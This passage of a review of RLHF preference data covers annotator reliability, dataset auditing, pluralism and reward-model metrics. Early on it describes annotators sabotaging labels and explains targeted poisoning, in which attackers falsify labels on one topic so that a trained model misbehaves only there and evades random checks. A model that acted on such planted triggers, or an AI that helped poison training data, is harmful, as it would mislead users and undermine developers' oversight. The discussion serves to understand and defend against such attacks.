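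Checks based on agreement could make this worse. Contractors who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other more than honest annotators do, so a system that estimates reliability from agreement would give them extra weight. OpenAI's project documents describe AI-detection software as unreliable and tell reviewers not to use it, but to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these clues are in written critiques, so when a contractor only chooses between two answers, reviewers have little to check except how long the choice took.

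Another contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. This is one anonymous account, and the contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference. Arithmetic supports that doubt. If honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time and 5% of annotators answer at random, the overall rate falls to 78.5%, or to 76% if that 5% always choose the worse answer. Scattered sabotage behaves much like random noise, and it is fairly easy to detect because a saboteur will fail any test item with a known answer.

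Organised attackers would do better to concentrate on one subject. Researchers studying poisoned feedback consider annotators who label most items honestly and lie only when a particular topic or phrase appears, so that the trained model misbehaves only there. Suppose 500 pairs in a dataset of 100,000 concern a certain drug, and attackers falsify 300 of those labels. That is 0.3% of the data, but even if the other annotators are right 80% of the time, only 32% of the labels about the drug will favour the better answer. The attackers would pass nearly every random check, and the developer could not weaken their influence by buying more labels on other subjects.

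## Which comparisons and whose judgments the data contain

Labels on other subjects can't dilute an attack on one subject or fill a gap in the data. A developer can learn what people want only where the paired responses differ, and only from the people who chose between them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish two properties of a dataset. Its *measurable preferences* are the ways the paired responses differ, such as in formality. Its *expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which response the annotators chose.

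### A preference that no label can reveal

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. But if a preference pair contains only secular replies, one suggesting talking to a friend and the other keeping a journal, a devout annotator and an atheist might well choose the same one, and neither label would show whether the annotator wanted any mention of faith.

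More labels on the same pair would not help. Let a reply's score be *wt* + *q*, where *t* is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, *w* is how much annotators value religious replies, and *q* covers everything else. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores:

$$r_A - r_B = w\,(t_A - t_B) + (q_A - q_B)$$

When both replies are secular, the first term is zero whatever the value of *w*. Any number of such labels would therefore be equally consistent with a strong preference for religious replies and a strong preference against them. The reward model will still score religious replies, but those scores will be extrapolated from pretraining or from other pairs.

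### Describing a dataset in words

Movva and colleagues' method can find such gaps automatically. It turns each response into an embedding and subtracts one embedding from the other, which leaves a list of 1,536 numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each list from 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the trait the feature represents.

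Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if its values correlate with the second model's answers. Neither step uses labels, so a developer can check what a dataset could measure before paying annotators.

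The last step brings in the labels. For each feature *j*, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell\big)$$

Here *z_j* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and *a*, *b_j* and *c* are fitted numbers. Without ℓ, the estimated effect of a feature such as bulleted lists could include annotators' preference for longer answers.

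The researchers also predicted the labels from all the features together and compared the predictions with those of a fine-tuned reward model. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, where the short list of features evidently misses most of what predicts the choices.

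These features correlate with people's choices but may not be the reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-percentage-point lower chance of a response winning, although about three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators probably disliked digressions rather than sustainability itself. When a user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, for instance, the losing answer urged them to rent or buy second-hand. A reward model can learn the correlation without the reason, and may then give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability even when it is relevant.

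### Opposite lessons about refusing

In HH-RLHF, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Movva and colleagues read the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest. Usually, one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. This preference may explain much of the drop in safety that Ivison and colleagues saw after training on Arena votes.

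Both sets of labels may be accurate, because the annotators were answering different questions. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer and then treated the other as preferred. Arena visitors presumably pick the answer that gives them what they asked for. A developer who pools the two datasets gets conflicting labels, and the average depends on how many pairs came from each.

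Movva and colleagues then took the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. They trained one reward model on the original data and another on the data with the swapped pairs. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the first model scored 8.9% and the second 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the first model had learned to favour unsafe answers from the original labels. Scores on other subjects, including maths and instruction following, did not change significantly.

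This small correction produced a large improvement, but the corrected reward model still failed on more than half of the safety items, and the researchers did not train a policy against it. The swaps also replaced the voters' choices with the researchers' view of what a model should refuse. The same 1,000 swaps changed Chatbot Arena's ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 66%, and the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

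### How sampling limits what a model can learn

The comparisons in a preference dataset depend greatly on where the responses come from, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used a single model and told it to write varied answers.

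Collecting answers from more models does not guarantee more variety in their content. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers, which came from one model, were similar in style but differed in content, for example in whether they offered practical steps or advice about one's outlook. PRISM's models were also told to keep answers to 50 words, so that length would not sway the ratings. The dataset therefore contains almost no evidence about how people judge long answers.

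Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose among four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some sets contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with survival values, meaning an emphasis on economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all the replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

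When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time. If every reply were equally likely to be traditional, the chance for each would be about 4%, and only about 8% of pairs would contain one traditional reply and one that wasn't. Fewer than 800 pairs in a dataset of 10,000 could then be used to measure a preference between the two. Making the model's word choices more random did not reliably help.

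Asking for all four replies at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values", raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

One experiment tested how the choice of responses affects training, using three versions of the PRISM data with the same prompts but different responses. An AI judge labelled every pair according to which response better fitted a chosen value, such as tradition. When the responses were sampled independently, even from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the original about half the time, as they would by chance. With negatively correlated responses, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results,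 so the experiment isolates the effect of the responses but doesn't show how much difference people would notice.

A model told to express different values may include them in responses where they don't belong, which is probably why advice on formal wear mentioned sustainability. The instruction also doesn't specify which values to express, so the responses will still lack differences that the model doesn't generate on its own.

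A common way of building pairs can even change the size of the scores that a reward model learns. Developers often have a model write *N* responses, pick the best as the chosen one, and pair it with another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry loss learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, the rejected response is a separate random sample from the same model. If there are many possible responses and no ties, their result reduces to:

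$$r(y) = (N-1)\,\ln F(y) + \text{constant}$$

*F(y)* is the share of the model's responses that are no better than *y*. The learned gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 when *N* = 2 and 4.1 when *N* = 8. These gaps correspond to a 64% and a 98% chance that the higher-ranked response is preferred. The judge's ranking is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the sampling.

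A large *N* makes each pair more decisive but leaves few pairs that compare two middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful. They also found that the learned gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality. A developer who needs the reward model to separate adequate medical answers from excellent ones should therefore sample more answers that fall between the two in quality.

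### Whether it matters who chooses

Even when responses are varied, the preferred ones depend on who judges them. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting samples of PRISM's US participants pick one model for everybody, based on each sample's average ratings, and then checking how other participants had rated that model. Small samples were more likely to pick a poor model. When only men chose, the outcome tended to be worse for the population as a whole. When 100 white participants chose, the population's average rating was higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

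Annotators' expertise matters as well as their demography. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Their labels still ranked six models in the same order, because most of the differences cancelled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, the choice of group would change the order 86% of the time.

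The choice of group can also affect which AI judge a developer trusts. All three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. A developer who validated a judge against crowdworkers would therefore overestimate how often it agreed with experts.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models on each social group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 5.0 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.7.

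Conservative participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them higher than white participants did. In each comparison, training on data from the group that gave the lower ratings produced the larger improvement. This doesn't mean that the other group cared less about empathy, and a model trained on that group's ratings may still suit it well.

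Other evidence suggests that demographic groups matter less. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) had 550 people choose between courses of action in written scenarios, and found that their tendency to favour a given trait was consistent across every demographic group recorded. The results may differ because Ali and colleagues chose a contentious topic and used a model without safety training to write the responses.

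Members of the same group also disagree a great deal. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In MultiPref, the two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between individuals often exceeded differences between demographic groups. A person's age, sex and politics poorly predict their answer on a particular pair, though recruiting a representative sample is still worthwhile.

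### Averaging, grouping or preserving disagreement

How a developer should treat disagreement among annotators depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles. Annotators may *extend* the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide, as InstructGPT's contractors did. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public.

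A majority vote makes sense when annotators extend the developer's judgment or give evidence about a fact, because there is one answer and disagreement is mostly error. It is the wrong way to measure what a community thinks. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, that percentage is the result, and recording only "offensive" loses it. When annotators have authority, the choice between a majority vote and some protection for minorities is a question of fairness, which accuracy alone can't decide.

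Ali and colleagues tested five treatments of a dataset in which about three people had rated each of 1,761 responses for toxicity. They fine-tuned models on each version of the data.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in the model's toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
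| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement made models safer, with a reduction 53% larger than under majority voting. But keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples as majority voting, and raters were unanimous on only about 15% of the responses. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, since both produce one rating per response, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2, so the average partly reflects the dissenting rating.

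The outcome measure is not neutral either, because an AI judge decided which models were less toxic and the participants disagreed about toxicity. A lower score shows that the models became less toxic by that judge's standard, but not that they served the dissenting raters better.

Choosing a single winner can also make people appear to disagree when they would accept several answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah and Sarawak to form Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of its judges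 accepted.

Chua and colleagues attribute much of this to different cultural and historical viewpoints, but their headline figure can't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each response had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted, about 81% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The study is better evidence that forced choices hide ties. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the more general point that an even split can come from two groups with lasting differences, from people who find both responses equally good, or from a mixture. Offering a "both are fine" option or asking the same people again would help separate these cases.

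Lasting divisions seem common in some datasets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that people's ratings often form clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around an average. It proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution over possible scores, which can have several peaks. Multiple peaks appeared more often for responses that had divided human raters.

Developers who want to model such divisions don't have to use demographic groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with each other. On subjective labelling tasks, this predicted labels better than either a majority vote or a separate model for each person, and it needed fewer models. Another approach, called LoRe and described in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), gives each person a mixture of a few shared reward functions:

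$$r_n(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{nk}\, v_k(x,y)$$

Here the *v_k* are the shared functions and *w_nk* is the weight person *n* gives to each. Once the shared functions are trained, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights. Both approaches require a record of who gave each label. LoRe can only represent people whose views are a mixture of those already in the data.

Modelling individuals also lets developers give each user a different model, but a chatbot that adapts to each user's politics may tell people only what they already believe. Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only harmless traits. In Community Alignment, the preference that varied most between people was for paragraphs over bulleted lists. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and a developer could give them paragraphs without affecting anyone's beliefs.

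### What better sampling cannot settle

A minority's preferences may have little effect on the trained model even when the dataset records them accurately. Suppose 60% of people want a secular reply to the grieving user and 40% want a religious one, and the starting model writes each kind equally often. The trained policy gives the secular reply 60% of the time when β = 1 but 98% of the time when β = 0.1, because a small β exaggerates a slight majority. Recruiting more religious annotators than their share of the population would change these percentages, but someone would have to decide how many more.

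If the prompt mentions a church, a reward model can learn to favour the religious reply in that context without overriding anyone's preferences. The policy could also ask the user for context. Some conflicts remain even when the context is clear. In PRISM's US sample, no model was the first choice more than 45% of the time, even when participants saw only four at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. Developers could choose the model with the highest average rating or the one that is least bad for its least satisfied users. That choice is about fairness, and a larger sample would only describe the conflict more precisely.

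Whoever collects the data also chooses which population to sample. Chatbot Arena samples real users, whose votes favour answers that could harm people who never visit the site. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for example when users want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Even a perfectly representative sample would reproduce any mistake that most people make.

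A company that recruits a representative panel could also claim more legitimacy for its model than the panel provides. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns against presenting annotators as independent while still overruling them or screening them for agreement with the developer, because this seems to shift responsibility for the model's behaviour onto people who didn't control it. Swapping the 1,000 Arena labels was a reasonable way to make a reward model safer, but a developer who does this can't say that the voters chose the result.

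## Which measurements predict a better model

Auditing a dataset can reveal a gap or an unwanted preference, but it doesn't show how well a policy trained on the data will perform. The surest test is to train a policy and judge its answers, which is slow. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, while the benchmark could score a typical reward model in about eight minutes. Developers therefore rely on diagnostic metrics, which are faster measurements of a dataset or of a reward model trained on it. These metrics help only if better scores correspond to better policies.

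### Agreement between annotators

The simplest metric is how often two annotators choose the same response. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors did so about 73% of the time, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed rate of agreement, and *p_e* is the rate expected if each annotator chose independently at their usual rates.

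Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each chooses the first-listed response half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%, so kappa is 0.23/0.50 = 0.46. If each chooses the first-listed response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and kappa falls to 0.05/0.32, or about 0.16. Most of the agreement could then come from a habit of picking the first response.

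Raw and chance-corrected agreement can differ in real data too. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) had four AI judges rate answers on several qualities. The judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful, yet kappa was lower for this quality than for the others. That can happen when one verdict is much more common than the other. If each judge called 85% of answers faithful, chance agreement would be 74.5% and kappa only 0.38. The disagreements had little effect in this case, because rebuilding the preference pairs from independent ratings reversed only 1.2% of them.

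Kappa corrects only for annotators' tendencies to favor the categories it counts, such as the first-listed response. Suppose two annotators ignore the content and each independently picks the longer response 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of pairs. If the developer has shuffled the order of the responses, each annotator picks the first-listed one half the time, so the formula assumes 50% chance agreement and gives a kappa of 0.36. This score comes entirely from a shared preference for length, though it could be mistaken for modest agreement about quality.

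High agreement between annotators shows that their labels are consistent, but the annotators may share the same error. In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other on over 90% of 300 samples, compared with nearly 80% for human annotators. The AI labels may have been more accurate, or the models may have made the same mistakes.

Data with low agreement can still be useful for training. In a project to make chatbots more engaging, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) compared reward models trained on unanimous labels from three annotators with others trained on single labels. The single-label models did well on a test set of unanimous pairs, but trained models scored hardly better than untrained ones on a test set of single labels.

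Random errors in test labels hide some of a model's improvement. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a reward model whose true accuracy rises from 60% to 80% appears to improve only from 54% to 62%. A developer with a limited number of repeated labels may therefore gain more by using them for testing than for training. *CharacterFlywheel* warns that factual tasks, unlike engagement, which is a matter of taste, may need stricter agreement in training as well.

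Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer a response, with little extra effort. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators choose between two responses and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. When some annotators gave a response stronger ratings, another annotator, whose rating the researchers had held back, was more likely to choose the same response. This again measures only consistency, since annotators can share a strong bias.

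### Accuracy on held-out pairs and benchmarks

A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Developers can measure it on pairs they kept out of training, but those labels have the same annotator biases as the training data. If the annotators favoured long answers, a reward model that learned to do the same will appear more accurate. Public benchmarks with checked answers reduce this problem, but their prompts and responses may be unlike those the policy will produce. Ivison and colleagues saw a reward model gain almost 19 points on the original RewardBench without producing a better policy.

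Malik and colleagues designed a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from chatbot users. In most sections, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They tested whether the scores predicted how well a reward model performs in two uses. In one of these, best-of-16, a Tülu 3 model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it scored highest. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

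They also used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO. Its average score on nine tests was 54.1 before this training. These are some of the results:

| Reward model's starting point | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
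| Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before preference training | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |

The reward model in the first row was the best of the 17 at picking answers but nearly useless for PPO. The benchmark did identify very bad reward models, including some the researchers had deliberately trained on flipped labels. But nine Tülu-based reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 produced policies within 1.2 points of each other, and the best policy came from the second-lowest scorer of the nine.

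Malik and colleagues attribute the failure among top-scoring reward models mainly to a mismatch between the policy and the reward model's starting model. Training the reward model on prompts unlike those used in PPO also hurt. They advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model related to one's own policy, instead of using the finished reward model. For a developer comparing datasets, this means using the same starting model for each one.

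Best-of-16 is also an easier use of a reward model, since it only selects among ordinary answers, while PPO keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that accuracy was more closely related to best-of-*n* results than to PPO results, and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies. A Llama 3.1 model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each ranked the responses to produce a preference dataset. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each dataset with DPO, then put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 38 rating points above the original model, and four of the nine scored slightly below it, though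 within the margin of error.

The researchers compared these ratings with their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. Accuracy on its 16,038 human-labelled pairs predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank 20 existing chatbots barely predicted them. Scores on a reward model's weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but all nine reward models were popular and high-scoring, and a narrow range of scores makes any relationship harder to see.

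The correlation of 0.77 is based on only nine reward models, so a standard 95% interval is wide, running from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had also compared many metrics before picking the best. The benchmark labels and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena. The study is good evidence that a benchmark can predict what Arena visitors will like, but those visitors often prefer answers that comply with toxic requests.

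A benchmark seems to predict a model's results best when it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark for individual preferences predicts best-of-*n* and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. Each paper introduced the benchmark it found more predictive, so independent tests would be useful.

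### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy counts whether the better response scores higher, but not by how much. Training depends on the size of the difference. In a simplified model of PPO-style training, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the push towards a response *y* is

$$\text{push}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\big]$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the policy writes *y*, and *r̄* is the average score of the policy's responses. Suppose the policy writes three responses equally often. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly, but the push towards the best is only a fortieth of what it would be with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

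In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread by reward variance, the average squared distance between *r(y)* and *r̄*. They prove that the minimum time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance to a thousandth therefore makes that minimum ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

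To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the policy itself, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels and measured the policy's true quality. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the correct scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of the six models.

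| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them artificial, so the exact values mean little.

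The first three rows also show that a developer can raise reward variance by choosing which responses to label. Labeling comparisons between the policy's own responses doubled the variance and improved accuracy on the text that PPO would produce. A developer who tested on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback would have reached the opposite conclusion.

High reward variance mostly makes training faster, but it can also speed up learning the wrong thing. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and true quality sometimes fell. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most but not true quality, because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, so a developer has to measure variance again for each policy.

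Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy metric by leaving out harmless errors. If the average score is 0.5 and a reward model gives a bad response 0.4 and a better one 0.3, the ranking is wrong, but training will still make the bad response rarer because its score is below average. An error can even help if it gives a mediocre but common answer a low score, which stops the policy from settling on that answer. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted metric usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

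### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A judge can choose the better response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but cites that reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write lists instead of being kind.

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two AI judges that write out their reasoning, were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, scoring 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, for example. Researchers used each judge to train a copy of the same policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

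Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether the judges' reasons matched them, so the metric partly measures agreement with Gemini. For HelpSteer3, though, Gemini based its explanations on human annotators' reviews, which gives developers another use for written reasons collected with each choice. The two judges also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse.

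### Calibration

The Bradley-Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability, and developers can check whether that probability is right. In a well-calibrated reward model, responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning do win about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions of similar size and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|w_b - p_b\big|$$

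Group *b* contains *n_b* of the *n* predictions. Their average predicted probability is *p_b*, and the share of those responses that won is *w_b*.

A reward model's calibration error can fall because its training data got worse. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of UltraFeedback's labels, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the model's predictions moved closer to 50%. For example, suppose a reward model gives a 90% chance to responses that win 72% of the time, a gap of 18 points. After training on corrupted labels, it might give 60% to responses that win 68% of the time. The gap is now only 8 points, but the model is right less often. In the extreme case, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the responses in each pair are randomly ordered, but it provides no signal for training a policy.

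The drop from 90% to 60% also shrinks the score difference from 2.2 to 0.41, so with the same β the policy would learn a much weaker preference. Calibration also depends on the test labels. If 70% of annotators choose a flattering but wrong answer, a reward model that gives it a 70% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated.

Developers can still use calibration alongside accuracy to detect overconfidence, but there is little evidence that calibration predicts policy quality. Shen and colleagues did not train any policies, and Frick and colleagues found that the confidence measures they tested predicted the final ratings no better than accuracy did.

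### Removing the pairs that a metric flags

Correlations between reward models can mislead because the models differ in size and starting point as well as in their data. A more direct test is to use a metric to clean a dataset, then train a policy on each version. This only works if the metric flags some pairs to clean. Djuhera and colleagues scored the responses in several public datasets with an independent reward model and found a noticeable number of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher. In such a pair, either the label or the reward model could be wrong.

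Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The methods fall into three families:

- Two methods have GPT-4o score both responses, then remove or flip any pair whose rejected response scores higher.
- Six use reward models. Some act on the pairs with the smallest gap between the chosen and rejected scores. Others let a committee of six public reward models vote on each label, and act when a majority, or all six, disagree with it.
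- Five use rules of thumb, such as keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts or removing responses that a language model finds too easy to predict from the prompt.

Yeh and Li trained a Llama 3 8B model on each cleaned dataset with DPO. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning then scored its answers. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Committee majority, remove | Committee majority, flip | GPT-4o, remove | Most complex prompts |
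|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 | 6.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs that a committee majority rejected was the only method that beat the original data on all four datasets. Only three of the 13 methods helped on UltraFeedback. Removing pairs with a small reward gap helped on Anthropic's data, where a similar selection had worked well for Lin and colleagues, but it lowered the UltraFeedback score from 4.11 to 3.89. The 6,000 complex prompts did better than all 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's training set, which is further evidence that much of that dataset adds little.

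Flipping labels usually did worse than removing the same pairs. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Flipping the label can't fix a pair like that, and some of the flagged labels were already correct. So the committee was useful partly because it detected bad pairs as well as wrong labels.

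Yeh and Li tested how far the gains carried over, but only for majority removal and selecting complex prompts. With the same Llama model and eight training algorithms, majority removal raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With the CPO algorithm on HelpSteer2, however, the score fell sharply, from 6.92 to 4.31.

The gains carried over less well to other base models. On four further models trained with DPO, majority removal always helped with Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. With UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the score in only three of eight cases, one of them by just 0.004. Selecting complex prompts helped in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, about what would be expected by chance. A developer can't assume that a filter chosen on one model and dataset will work on another.

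A reward model also did the scoring, and its preferences may overlap with those of the committee that filtered the data. Two other reward models mostly confirmed the ranking of the methods, although one scored majority removal slightly worse than no cleaning on UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li also report comparisons by GPT-4o, but these count ties as successes, so two equally good models would both score above 50% if any answers tied. In one case, cleaning the dataset gave a success rate of 55.5% even though the average score roughly halved.

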